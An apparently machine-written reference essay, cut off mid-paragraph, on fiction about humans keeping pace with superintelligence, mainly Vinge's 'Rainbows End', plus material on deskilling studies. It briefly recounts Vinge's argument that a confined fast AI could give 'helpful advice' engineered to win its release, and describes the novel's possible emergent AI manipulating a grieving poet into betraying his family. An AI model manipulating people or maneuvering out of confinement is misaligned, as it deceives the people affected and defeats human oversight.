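# Fiction in Which Humans Keep Intellectual Pace Through Augmentation or Uploading

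## What does it mean for humans to keep pace with greater minds?

Fiction about superintelligence, meaning a mind far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work, is often about what such a mind would do to people. Some stories are instead about whether people could change themselves enough to keep up with it. Their characters wear computers, take drugs, alter their children's genes, or give up their bodies and live as software. These are all forms of augmentation, which is any addition or alteration that raises a person's mental abilities, whether worn, implanted, genetic or in software. An unaugmented human has an ordinary biological brain and no such addition.

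Four works differ on how far augmentation or uploading could take a person and on who would miss out: Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), Ted Chiang's very short story "Catching crumbs from the table" (2000), Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) and Vernor Vinge's *Rainbows End* (2006).

### The problem as Vinge put it

Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and also wrote science fiction. According to the *Intelligence* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, much recent fiction about amplified minds draws on his idea of a technological Singularity.

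Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Part of his reasoning came from I. J. Good, who had pointed out in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that beat people at every such activity would therefore design better machines than people could, and those machines would design better ones again. Vinge compared the result to the rise of humans among the animals. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, while humans can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster. Greater minds would outpace humans in the same way, and past that point,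 which he called the Singularity, existing models of the world would be useless.

In an interview with *Lightspeed*, Vernor Vinge explained why the arrival of superintelligence would differ from earlier upheavals. If someone brought Mark Twain into the twenty-first century, he would understand it after a day or two of explanation, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Vinge thought that people facing a superintelligent civilization would be in the goldfish's position.

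He did not think anyone could prevent this. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a ban would only ensure that somebody else made the advance first. He also doubted that confinement would work, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would have plenty of time to devise "helpful advice" that also led to its release.

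If people can neither stop greater minds nor lock them up, they might still join them. Vinge listed four possible routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvements to the human brain. The first is what most people mean by artificial intelligence. Vinge called the network and interface routes Intelligence Amplification, or IA, and in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge 2005) he included biological improvement as well. Someone who amplifies their own intelligence hopes to become the superintelligence rather than have to deal with it as a separate mind. Vinge recalled telling a friend in robotics that the world after the Singularity would be unintelligible. The friend replied that it would be intelligible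 to anyone riding the curve of rising intelligence, which he intended to do.

Vinge expected amplification to be the easier route, because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in humans. He also thought it was already well under way, unnoticed. He guessed in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. The research he wanted to see included chess tournaments open to teams of people and computers, and interfaces that did not tie the user to one spot.

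Vinge had hoped that amplification would also be clearly safer, but admitted he could not show it. An informal reviewer pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". His friend Mike Gannis objected that human minds carry millions of years of violent evolutionary history, which a machine designed from scratch might lack. Vinge called this objection valid. In 2005 he proposed encouraging public research and spreading the benefits to as many people as possible, which addresses the worry about elites better than it addresses Gannis's objection.

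Vinge's 1993 paper distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, which is better in some way that speed does not capture. He doubted that a dog's mind running at enormous speed would reach a single human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. This poses a harder problem for augmentation, because speed and memory are what computers supply most readily. If the gap between people and greater minds resembles the gap between dogs and people, even excellent tools may not let a person keep pace. Vinge allowed that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first, so a good deal depends on what the augmentation changes.

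### Three ways to change a mind

The mildest way to keep pace is to wear a computer, in clothing or glasses for instance, and learn to work with it. This does not alter the brain. The learning matters as much as the hardware, because someone who cannot ask good questions will get little from the computer.

A second way to keep pace is to alter the brain itself with drugs, implants or genes. According to Vinge, an implant carrying only 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who otherwise have to work through menus, and its electrodes might not need to hit exact targets because brains learn flexibly. A link to the optic nerve could carry about a million bits per second, but it would require detailed knowledge of how vision is wired and a huge number of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast channel alongside the brain's existing ones is harder still. Vinge suggested trying this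 while the brain is still forming, starting with animal embryos. If no other method works, the deepest alterations won't be available to anyone already born.

The third way is uploading, which means copying the structure of a brain into software that then runs as a mind. It is not among Vinge's four routes, but the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Posthuman* describes it as the most popular route beyond humanity in stories since the 1980s. Software can be copied and can run faster on faster hardware, but neither solves the dog problem. Solving it requires editing the mind, which is at least easier in software than in tissue.

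### Using, understanding, adding, having a say

"Keeping pace" with greater minds can mean being able to use what they produce, to understand it, to add to it, or to have a say in what happens with it. Characters in a story may be able to do one of these things but not the others. None of the four writers uses this division, which is this reference's own, but it helps in comparing them.

A woman with a chest infection takes a course of antibiotics and recovers. The drug is the result of a great deal of chemistry and microbiology, and it works as well for her as it would for a professor of either subject. She may have no idea how it kills bacteria without killing her own cells. She could not have discovered it and cannot improve it. No one asked her whether farmers should give the same drug to healthy cattle.

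People can also understand an idea without being able to add to it, as when a student follows a proof that she would never have found. A legislator who knows no chemistry can vote to ban a pesticide, so he has a say without understanding the subject. In practice, though, he depends heavily on his advisers, and more so as the subject gets harder.

Vinge's hopes for amplification combined some of these. In his 2005 talk, he said it might let researchers "keep up" as the runaway approached, so that people could bring some thought and control to the transition even if it did not slow down. He hoped that people would understand the transition and, through that understanding, have a say in it. He expected much less for people who stayed unaltered. In the best future he could describe in 1993, they would be treated kindly and might even appear to be masters of godlike slaves. They could use nearly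 everything, but would have a say only as a courtesy from the greater minds.

### Earlier stories

By then, writers had been imagining greater minds for most of a century. In *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents*, Chiang traces the theme to J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), a novel about a prodigiously intelligent child. EBSCO's *Brain Wave by Poul Anderson* explains that in Anderson's 1954 novel, the whole world becomes cleverer at once when the Earth drifts out of a force field that had been holding brains back for millions of years. The old society falls apart, and Black Gate's *Humanity Uplifted* notes that a minority who preferred life before the change try to restore the field and fail. Daniel Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon" (1959, expanded into a novel in 1966) is about a single man, Charlie Gordon, who has an intellectual disability and undergoes a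 procedure that temporarily makes him a genius. His own doctors cannot keep up with him. Reactor's *The Rat Race* (2024) describes a scene in which Charlie refutes much of what Professor Nemur, the head of the project, is telling his colleagues. Charlie cites an article only days old, which Nemur has not read because there is no English translation. When the effect wears off, Charlie, who tells the story through his diaries, loses the understanding he had gained.

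Stories linking a brain to a computer came a little later. The earliest that Vinge knew of was Anderson's "Kings Who Die" (1962). Vinge wrote his own, "Bookworm, Run!", the same year, while still at high school, and it appeared in 1966. Until then, according to Hugo Book Club Blog's *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024), fiction about joining people to machines had dealt with stronger bodies or with doubts about identity. Vinge's hero is a chimpanzee whose intelligence rises only to the human level. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction observes that choosing an animal or a person of low intelligence produces an improved mind the reader can still understand. When Vinge later tried something closer to a story about an amplified human, the editor John W. Campbell turned it down. "Sorry—you can't write this story," his letter began. "Neither can anyone else." In a recollection preserved in *Vinge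 law*, Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or write about them as children or in disguise. He had more success with *True Names* (1981), in which hackers meet and fight in a shared virtual world, years before most readers had seen a computer network.

Campbell's objection limits what any of these stories can show. An author with an ordinary brain can describe people who fall behind, or who have changed a little, far more convincingly than people who have fully kept up.

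### Four versions of the attempt

*Rainbows End* is set in San Diego in 2025. Medicine can cure Alzheimer's disease, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*, and people move through streets overlaid with private and shared virtual scenes. In MIT Technology Review's *Vinge's Singular Vision* (2006), Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, describes a society whose schools teach "Search and Analysis" to the young and to the rejuvenated old, including Robert Gu, a recovering poet who has to retrain.

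*Diaspora* opens in 2975, when most humans are digital personalities living in underground virtual cities (Kirkus Reviews, *Diaspora*). Egan calls such a city a polis and its inhabitants citizens. Not all citizens are uploads in the strict sense. In the opening chapter, *Orphanogenesis*, software grows a new citizen from a string of code without copying a brain (Egan, 1997). Citizens can pursue mathematics in the Truth Mines. A small number of people, the fleshers, keep biological bodies. Some fleshers stay close to the ancestral form, and others have altered themselves, sometimes drastically (Yee, 2000, *Diaspora*).

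*Accelerando* follows three generations of one family through the twenty-first century. Manfred Macx carries computers in the lining of his clothes and sees the internet through his glasses. His daughter Amber travels to another star as an upload. Her son Sirhan lives among refugees from Economics 2.0, a system of exchange too complex for human minds. Stross conceived the book while working in a British software business that was growing by 30 percent a month. The American Interest quotes him wondering what kind of person could live at the edge of a singularity, "keeping pace" while the world changed by the hour. Vinge praised the book as the most courageous attempt at the subject, but added that Stross did not seriously claim to know what the 2070s would be like.

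Chiang's story first appeared in *Nature* on 1 June 2000, and Black Gate notes that he retitled it "The Evolution of Human Science" for his 2002 collection. Its metahumans get their minds from genetic treatment before birth, and ordinary people cannot follow their thought. 4 gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020) describes the story's human scientists as interpreting metahuman work instead of doing original research.

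All four works suggest that the change that lets someone keep up may replace them with somebody else. Vinge had already raised this doubt in 1993 about the best future he could imagine. He wrote that a mind that never grows would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. So it must grow, but he wondered how much sympathy a vastly enlarged mind could still feel for the person it started as. Even in *Rainbows End*, the mildest of the four, a person who absorbs a new language too quickly may get stuck in it for good. Egan's citizens can rewrite what they value, and Stross's characters learn that the extensions they need to participate fully in the new economy would end them as conscious human beings. In Chiang's story, no ordinary adult catches up, only children who were augmented from the start.

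## How does the poet in Rainbows End learn to live and work again?

Robert Gu, the poet in *Rainbows End*, has been dying of Alzheimer's disease for years when readers first meet him. Vinge (2006) narrates the start of his recovery as Gu, still confused, experiences it. Gu sits in a wheelchair, sees mostly blurs and wants to go home to the mountain town where he grew up. He believes the large man who feeds him is a thug posing as his son, but the man really is his son Bob, a lieutenant colonel in the Marines. When Bob's daughter Miri takes him around the neighborhood, Gu mistakes her for his little sister Cara and is delighted to be with her again. That night he stays awake thinking, and eventually remembers that Cara died in 2006, at fifty-one, and that by then they had not spoken for years.

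Gu weighs eighty pounds when the medical school of the University of California, San Francisco, takes him on for a new treatment. It works where years of conventional care have failed, and his doctors also regrow his bones. Russ Allbery, in a 2007 review, says Gu "hit the genetic jackpot" and ends up looking eighteen. Sellar explains in *Rainbows End, by Vernor Vinge* that life extension in the novel consists of separate treatments for particular conditions, and that each works only on some people. People can therefore try to catch up with 2025 only if they have had the right kind of illness.

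Bob has mixed feelings about his father's recovery. Gu was one of America's most beloved poets, but he treated most people badly, and Bob thinks a film about his return would be called "The Return of the SOB". Gu has few friends left, and he is about to enter a world where people do almost everything by cooperating.

### What Gu cannot see

Everyone in the house except Gu wears a computer. On one of his first clear evenings, he notices his son Bob talking to somebody Gu can't see, and he also concludes that the family doesn't own a television. Bob is talking to his wife Alice, who is supporting an American delegation in Jakarta and appears to him as an image with a sunlit harbor behind her.

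Vinge adapted part of the novel for *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine. *Synthetic Serendipity* (Vinge, 2004) leaves out Gu and renames the people around him, but shows the school and the wearable system in detail. The magazine printed it alongside a technical guide, *Mike Villas's World* (Goldstein, 2004), which explains how such a system might work.

Wearers control the computer through their clothing. Electrodes against the skin detect the small electrical signal a muscle produces when it contracts, and conductive threads carry that signal to chips in the garment. Software determines whether the wearer meant the movement and, if so, looks it up in a library of gestures. A practiced wearer can open a menu with a shrug or send a silent message with twitches that nobody else notices. Characters use silent messaging constantly, often to discuss the person they are talking to. One engineer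 told Goldstein that people could learn this kind of control as long as the device gave consistent feedback. Gu therefore has to train his muscles as well as learn what the computer can do.

The output goes to contact lenses, which draw images over whatever the wearer is looking at. To keep a virtual castle on its hill when the wearer's head moves, the system needs the exact position of everything. Vinge solves this with localizers, tiny radio nodes that time pulses to and from neighbors within 10 to 20 meters. The network calculates its own layout from millions of these measurements.

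Wearers can share what they see. In the *Spectrum* story, a boy named Mike Villas turns the canyon on his way to school into a cartoon landscape with a castle and waits for his two friends to accept the view. They tell him it is old stuff, so he drops it. Students have less choice about other overlays, such as the school news that covers the school's inside walls every morning. The school also rearranges the building overnight, and students find their classrooms by following arrows that only wearers can see.

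### Search and analysis

Gu goes back to school at Fairmont High, which, unusually, teaches its adult students alongside teenagers. Its most important subject is search and analysis, taught by Louise Chumlig. MIT Technology Review notes that the novel calls this subject "the heart of the economy".

Because everyone can look up any fact instantly, nobody earns a living by remembering them. Thinking of a question that will get a useful answer is still hard, and so is persuading the right people to work on it. Characters post problems on answer boards, where strangers with similar interests work on them, usually for free. Even Rabbit, a mysterious fixer in the novel's spy plot, admits that the boards are almost as good as he is and a thousand times cheaper. In class, Chumlig's students practice turning one set of results into the next question.

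This only works for people who already know something. Someone who doesn't know what a ribosome is will get nothing out of a genetics board, however good the interface. Chumlig tells her class that they have "got to know something about something" and recommends that they study.

Chumlig also teaches her students to trade answers. They all want to be coordinators, who bring other people's talents together and get most of the fame and money, but she warns them that pure coordinators are rare. She says most people should find out what they do better than others, contribute answers in that area, and expect answers in return.

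The *Spectrum* story shows how little someone in such a network may understand. A stranger disguised as a giant lizard pays Mike to befriend the old people at school. The lizard is working for somebody else and says it has only a vague idea of their aims. Mike suspects he might be setting people up for blackmail, but he takes the job anyway. His friends get an A for a shop project that arrived by courier from Vancouver, and they are relieved that the teacher didn't ask them to explain it.

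Vinge had already written about this world in "Fast Times at Fairmont High" (2001), a novella about a thirteen-year-old named Juan Orozco and his final exams. Juan has to complete one project with any resources he can find and another without the network. SFFaudio's *Review of Fast Times at Fairmont High by Vernor Vinge* identifies the off-line project as the center of the plot. This requirement suggests that the school does not think searching is enough. Vinge argued in an interview with Moravec, in *The Singularity and schools*, that schools should teach children how to learn, and Moravec traces the same idea through the novella.

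Vinge thought the underlying problem was real. In 2012 he told Paul Costello, in *A singularity sensation*, that the world had a "data glut", and that drawing conclusions from so much information was becoming more than unaided humans could do. He saw two remedies. One was to have machines do some of the analysis, as IBM's Watson had done on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which would at least let the people in charge keep some track of events. The other was to draw on the billions of intelligent people already alive. Vinge believed that large populations coordinating over a network, with the right automation, could outdo any institution.

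*Rainbows End* relies heavily on the second remedy, though Vinge shows that it doesn't always work. Its intelligence agencies use swarms of analysts who can sift a thousand conjectures at once, but MIT Technology Review notes that the analysts sometimes get stuck arguing about procedure.

### The lost poetry

Gu doesn't want any of this. He was proud of avoiding technology, and he expects to write poems again. He wakes with ideas, and even plans for whole blocks of verse. But in a line Shmoop's *Character Analysis* quotes from the novel, "he didn't have the words and phrases that made ideas into beauty."

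He takes this badly. According to Shmoop's *Rainbows End Chapter 7 Summary*, he searches the house for paper books and finds some of his old ones in the basement, but they don't help him. When Miri tries to cheer him up, he insults her until she cries. Bob then tells him to move out at the end of the semester and adds, according to Shmoop's *Rainbows End Chapter 8 Summary*, that his old friends are avoiding him because nobody really likes him.

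Treatment gives Gu back a working mind, along with what Allbery describes as a "new and unwanted talent for math and engineering". Gu blames the Alzheimer's cure for destroying his gift for poetry, but Shmoop's character analysis points out that the novel never fully explains the loss. The disease could have destroyed the gift before doctors treated him.

While Gu is watching students play a game after school, an unseen visitor promises to get the biotech laboratories to produce a cure that will restore his lost gift for poetry. Gu calls him the Mysterious Stranger, after the devilish figure in Mark Twain's unfinished book. According to Shmoop's *The Mysterious Stranger*, Gu must in return go along with a group of elderly conspirators who oppose the shredding of library books for digitization. The Stranger also wants him to betray Alice, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books.

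The same essay treats the Stranger and Rabbit as a single artificial intelligence that emerged from the network. Stewart Brand only raised this as a question in MIT Technology Review, and some of the novel's spies suspect it but cannot prove it. If the essay is right, Gu has met something close to the greater mind that Vinge predicted, one that understands exactly what he has lost and uses that against him.

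### Trading lessons with Juan

Juan Orozco is older in the novel and is struggling in Chumlig's composition class. Gu is struggling too and can't see most of the compositions because they include virtual scenery. According to Shmoop's *Rainbows End Chapter 6 Summary*, Gu watches Juan's performance on a separate viewscreen and decides that the boy has impressive technology but no talent. Chumlig suggests that Juan find someone to work with, then asks Gu to perform. Gu's poem amazes Juan.

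Juan teaches Gu to use wearable computers, and in exchange Gu teaches Juan to write. Gu can no longer write a great line, but he can still recognize a weak one and explain what is wrong with it. His praise is grudging. Shmoop's *Juan Orozco* quotes a line about Juan from the novel, "He could write complete sentences intentionally." Still, Juan keeps improving.

Gu's lessons involve more people than he realizes. Miri supervises Juan by silent message while he teaches Gu and a classmate, Xiu Xiang. Xiang and Gu's ex-wife, Lena, also take part in the exchange, but Gu sees none of the messages. Miri and Lena try to stop Juan from explaining silent messaging, in case Gu works out that people are discussing him. Gu is surprised when Xiang sends him a silent message anyway.

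One lesson is a game in which players in California and South America operate a virtual monster together. Network delays make the monster fall apart, and everyone laughs except Gu, who sees a serious problem and wants to solve it. Soon the problem interests him more than talking about his own poetry does.

He and Juan make it their final project, which they have to perform in public. As Shmoop's *Juan and Robert's Final Project* explains, an orchestra and chorus in Boston must perform with an orchestra and chorus in Punta Arenas, at the southern end of Chile. The cities are about 10,600 kilometers apart, so even light takes around 35 milliseconds to travel between them. If the singers in Chile follow the beat they hear from Boston, Boston will hear them at least 70 milliseconds late. If Boston waits for them, everyone slows down.

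A faster cable can't fix this, because nothing travels faster than light, so the software has to hide the delay. Goldstein's guide describes a similar problem with shared virtual scenes, which the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier thought needed delays of 10 milliseconds or less. For people on opposite sides of a continent, Lanier proposed putting computers halfway between them to predict what each would see next. Gu writes an algorithm to keep the musicians together. Afterwards, in Shmoop's *Rainbows End Chapter 34 Summary*, an old acquaintance remarks that people could once have patented work like this. Gu admits that most of the poetry was Juan's.

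### The other returning students

The teenagers call rejuvenated old people "retreads". Mike Villas says the really competent ones never come to Fairmont, because they are rich and famous and own most of the real world. Gu's retread classmates are the ones who have not reached that position so far. Vinge told Costello that old people have most of the money but not much energy, and that if the average eighty-year-old were as alert as a fifty-year-old, old people could soon turn society upside down.

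Xiu Xiang comes closest. Her counterpart in the *Spectrum* story, Xiaowen Xu, has doctorates in physics and electrical engineering and once designed a chip that now appears in the museum section of a parts catalog. Medicine has given her back the energy she had at sixty, but she can't follow a current technical paper, and she reads the catalog on a laptop as if it were printed. When Mike, who is close to failing basic mathematics, shows her the catalog as he sees it, she notices that some tiny wings look unstable. She works out how to power them with almost no help. He stabilizes them in less than an hour with ready-made software, whereas she would have needed days to set up the simulations. By the end of the afternoon their machines are flying, and another team has asked to use her power solution.

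Winston Blount, a former university administrator, never had dementia, so his problem is different. The story's version of him, Ralston Blount, refused to wear a computer while he was still powerful, because he thought it demeaning, "like an executive doing his own typing". The university pushed him into retirement. After four semesters at Fairmont he owns the equipment, but when Mike sends him a silent message, he answers out loud. His talent was for running things, but Chumlig has to tell him that administration has changed a lot. He has no skill like Xu's instinct for power supplies to offer in exchange.

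Tommie Parker, another of the library conspirators, won't wear a computer. He carries a laptop and boasts that he sees the illusions only when he wants to. Xiang thinks he is just afraid. His laptop also contains illegal equipment that can shut down surveillance, which makes him useful to people with something to hide.

Native intelligence doesn't separate those who recover from those who don't. Xu doubts that she is as intelligent as she used to be, and Blount seems as sharp as some of the teenagers. Xu does better once she accepts help from a boy who knows much less than she does and has something to give him in return. Being able to afford the best beginner's wearable on the market also helps her. Gu has the same advantages, and his family keeps helping him after he has insulted them.

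### How far Gu catches up

Gu can use his world's technology fairly soon. He rides in self-driving cars before he has learned much else, and Juan's lessons let him see and share the overlays. He also adds to the technology, which few of the characters around him manage, by creating an algorithm with an aptitude he didn't want, in a field he once looked down on. The algorithm is a more convincing success than learning to work the lenses because it solves a problem that people who grew up with the network couldn't solve.

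His understanding is patchier. He knows a great deal about synchronization but very little about the people around him, including who is coaching his tutor and who the Stranger is. Most people in the book have similar gaps. Nobody sees the whole of a network like this one, and even the spies who hire Rabbit don't know what Rabbit is.

Gu has the least success in getting a say in the systems he now depends on. He takes a car into the desert to escape the network, but the car stops where the road data ends. He walks on into the dark, and a voice in his ear tells him that he still has emergency wireless. The government controls every processor at the lowest level, through what the novel calls the Secure Hardware Environment. The library shreds most of its books while the project is supposedly on hold. The Los Angeles Review of Books credits a "motley crew of teenagers, geriatrics, and military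 officers" with defeating the mind-control plot at the end. Ordinary people can therefore still affect events in an emergency, but this gives Gu no regular influence.

All of this is also a fairly gentle test of keeping pace, because apart from Rabbit, Gu only has to keep up with other people, who have better tools and more practice. Even so, Vinge told Costello that people who don't take well to networked collaboration were at a substantial disadvantage, and that he might be one of them.

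## Which skills are lost in Rainbows End, and do real tools cause the same loss?

The technology that lets Robert Gu work again has also left the people around him unable to do some things that earlier generations could do for themselves. This is deskilling, which means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a tool does the work.

People can lose a skill by not using it. A pianist who stops practicing gets worse, but can recover by practicing again. People can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. A child who grows up with no piano in the house needs an instrument and a teacher. Other skills stop being needed. Hardly anyone can shoe a horse today, but few people own a horse, so most can do without the skill.

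Skills can also decay for reasons unrelated to technology. In Vinge's *Spectrum* story, the engineer Xiaowen Xu says her skills "have just rusted away". She retired from Intel in 2005 and couldn't get consulting work during a war. Then her girlfriend died, and after a while she no longer had the energy to care. No machine took over her work, and much of her ability comes back once she has a project and a partner. The novel's three main cases of loss are harder to reverse.

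### Just-in-time training

Students at Fairmont High have to learn things slowly, while just-in-time training installs a skill or a language quickly, at some risk to the mind. The Los Angeles Review of Books describes the knowledge as going directly into the brain, and the fan wiki TV Tropes suggests that each treatment adds a single skill. Someone trained this way in Mandarin can speak it without having to look up phrases on a wearable computer and judge whether they fit.

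In principle, just-in-time training is the most powerful augmentation in the book. Wearable computers mostly help people use what others know, while this training is meant to let them understand it. But its side effects are so severe that, according to TV Tropes, nobody outside the intelligence community may use it. Civilians still know about it. In Shmoop's *Rainbows End Chapter 10 Summary*, Gu's granddaughter Miri and her online friends discuss it as one of several illegal ways to help him. She chooses a much safer one, finding him a graduate student who wants to talk about his old poems.

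Carlos Rivera, a librarian who joins the conspirators trying to save the university's books, learned Mandarin through military training. The training worked, but he now sometimes lapses into Mandarin without meaning to. People who study a language for years also practice switching in and out of it, and rapid training presumably skips that practice.

Gu's daughter-in-law Alice, a Marine officer, fares much worse. The Mysterious Stranger, who has promised to restore Gu's poetry, gets him to plant a box in the bathroom she uses. According to Shmoop's *Rainbows End Summary*, the box leads to Alice's breakdown on the night of the fight at the library, when the people defending the laboratories need her most. Like Rivera, she has taken in something that can push her own mind aside, and an enemy who knows this can use it against her.

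Alice is recovering when the book ends, but she has gone back into the training program. TV Tropes connects her return to the great powers' panic at learning that somebody has subverted the secure hardware they all rely on. Kara.Reviews' *Review of Rainbows End* counts the resulting strain on her marriage among the book's few genuine attempts at tragedy. The decision fits Vinge's 1993 argument about why nobody could stop the development of greater minds. A government that needs an expert this week can't wait for someone to finish a degree, and it will worry that its rivals aren't waiting either. So the military keeps using a treatment it knows can seriously harm the people who take it.

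Of the three kinds of loss, this is closest to decay, because Rivera had full command of his own speech and now has it only some of the time. Unlike the pianist's decline, though, his doesn't come from lack of practice. He speaks English every day, and it is hard to see how more practice would help him.

### Machines that nobody can open

Gu has a talent for engineering after his treatment, but he finds very little to practice it on. Most machines in the novel's 2025 have "no user-serviceable parts inside", a phrase quoted by Kara.Reviews. Engineers build things by joining sealed modules, and only the manufacturers know what the modules contain. According to TV Tropes, this protects copyrights and trade secrets and is supposed to make engineering simpler.

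Ready-made software makes engineering simpler, as Mike Villas's did when he and Xu built their flying machines. Nobody could build anything complicated if they had to understand every part of it first.

Gu is furious about it anyway. He uses a device that shoots a beam of ball bearings to try to force open a sealed box under the hood of a car, and the box explodes. His anger is odd, since he was proud of avoiding technology before he fell ill. His classmate Xiu Xiang, the novel's version of Xu, has more reason to be angry, since she was once an expert. The Los Angeles Review of Books quotes a scene in which Xiang studies a wrecked transport tray and tells Gu that its batteries shouldn't have been able to do what he did with it. She starts explaining the mathematics, and Juan Orozco, who is listening, saves her explanation without trying to follow it.

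Juan never learned mathematics in the first place, and a world full of sealed boxes gives him little reason to. This kind of loss is easy to overlook because the people who suffer it have nothing to compare themselves with. Xu nearly cries in class over what she can no longer do, while Juan just presses save. According to Strange Horizons, the same thing is happening to the arts in the novel. Anyone can make a film with the available software, but creativity is declining because people skip the time, study and struggle that real learning takes. Juan gets writing lessons from Gu, but no one could teach him to repair a car unless the manufacturer let them open it.

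The *Spectrum* story shows how far this dependence goes. The walls of Fairmont High stand like a house of cards and sway slightly all day while an automatic system keeps them balanced. Mike's mother has complained at a parents' meeting that one second of system failure would bring everything down. Mike points out that such buildings are cheap and can handle a big earthquake almost as easily as the morning breeze. Both are right, but none of the parents could keep the walls up if the system stopped.

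People can't get into their own machines partly because of trade secrets and partly because the machines contain the government's Secure Hardware Environment. An essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books imagines a bank robber whose getaway car locks its doors and drives him to the nearest police officer. A person could know everything about such a car and still not control it. The essay argues that Vinge is less worried that tools will make people stop thinking, which was Plato's worry about writing and memory, than that they will take away people's liberty while seeming to give them more of it. The sealed machines fit that reading, since Juan would still lack permission to open the box even if he studied everything he had never learned.

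### Shredding the library

The third case takes place in the Geisel Library at the University of California, San Diego, where a project run by Max Huertas is digitizing the whole collection. Campus Technology's *We Had to Destroy the Library in Order To Save It* (2007) quotes the scene in which Gu sees how. Workers pull books off the shelves and throw them into a shredder labeled a "custom debinder". The scraps blow down a long fabric tunnel lined with thousands of tiny cameras, which photograph each scrap repeatedly from all sides. Software then uses the pictures to reassemble the pages and read the text. The scraps drop into a bin, and the machine moves another foot into the stacks, leaving empty shelves behind it.

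The book shredding in *Rainbows End* has a sensible rationale, which DD-B's *Book Note* traces to the assumption that software will keep getting faster more quickly than physical devices do. Turning pages without damaging them is slow mechanical work, so if computing is nearly free, it is more efficient to tear the book up and have software reconstruct the text from the pieces.

The people who object are mostly old, and include Winston Blount, Tommie Parker and Rivera, who works at the library. Gu has personal reasons to join them even before the Stranger gets involved, because paper books belong to the life in which he was a great poet. Even people who don't love paper have reason to object, because if the software puts two scraps together wrongly, nobody can check the original page.

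The main argument for the project is that it gives more people access to the books. As Sellar reads the novel, people are destroying libraries worldwide to force their books into the public domain, because once the paper copies are gone, anyone can have the electronic ones. Few people could ever visit the stacks in San Diego. In a society that relies on search and analysis, text that a computer can't search is also nearly useless for most purposes.

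DD-B thinks the conflict is artificial. Most books in any library exist in many copies, so losing one copy is trivial compared with gaining a good scan. A few books are rare or valuable as objects, and people could raise money to scan those gently, but nobody in the novel proposes this. Kara.Reviews wonders whether the shredding is so absurd that Vinge meant it as satire on the obsession with the newest digital technology, but isn't quite persuaded. DD-B's objection is strong, but it is not much comfort to the protesters, who would keep a few shelves of rare books and lose everything else.

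Companies have since done something similar for a different purpose. In his June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the American judge William Alsup described how Anthropic, an AI developer, bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. He held that this was lawful, partly because each scan replaced a copy Anthropic had bought and Anthropic did not distribute the scans. The argument from access does not apply here, since the public did not get a new library.

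In the novel, people who don't care about books use the protest to cover a break-in at the biotech laboratories. Rabbit encourages two groups of fans to fight over how the library should look to people wearing computers. During the riot, hackers make the building walk, using motors the architects put in for earthquakes. The shredders still finish the job, but according to Campus Technology, the protesters delay Huertas long enough for a Chinese-backed coalition to beat him by using the same technology on the British Museum and Library. Parker hands Gu the result on a plastic card that holds 128 petabytes and costs $19.99. Its library section is twenty times the size of what Huertas took from San Diego. Looking at the top directory makes Gu feel as if he were standing on a high mountain, although he tells Parker the card "doesn't seem like much".

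Nobody needs to know how to shelve, catalog or find a book by walking along the stacks to use the card, so those skills are obsolete in the same way as the blacksmith's. The protesters mostly mourn the books themselves, which is a different sort of loss. It is hard to say how many other skills this society has outgrown. Kara.Reviews complains that Vinge barely shows what people do for a living, apart from academics and the military, and only occasionally mentions old people retraining because their jobs have disappeared.

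A skill also becomes necessary again when its replacement stops working, as Manfred Macx discovers in *Accelerando* when someone steals his glasses. Vinge jokes about this in *Rainbows End* when the conspirators are under the laboratories and about to lose their connection, and Rabbit manages to send them a document explaining "How To Survive and Prosper During the Next Thirty Minutes".

### What doctors, students and programmers lose

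Just-in-time training has no real counterpart to test, because nobody can yet install a language such as Mandarin in a person. But experiments that gave people an AI tool and then tested them without it now provide some evidence about skills that decay and skills that people never learn.

The best-known evidence of skill decay comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI system to point out suspicious growths. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and in the three months after, when doctors used the AI in only some examinations. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent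 of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. All 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A drop of six percentage points in a few months would be alarming if the AI caused it, but the study can't establish that, because it was observational and compared patients from different periods. The centers were also much busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies including the AI-assisted ones, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Even with the AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, lower than their earlier rate without it, so something besides dependence on the tool had probably changed. The study is a reason to take skill decay seriously and to run a randomized trial, but it doesn't show whether the doctors would recover after a few weeks without AI.

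The evidence on learning is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned people to tools. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a math topic, the students practiced, and then they took an exam without help. Some classes practiced with only their books and notes, some with a GPT-4 chatbot that behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT, and some with a version instructed to give teacher-written hints and withhold the answer.

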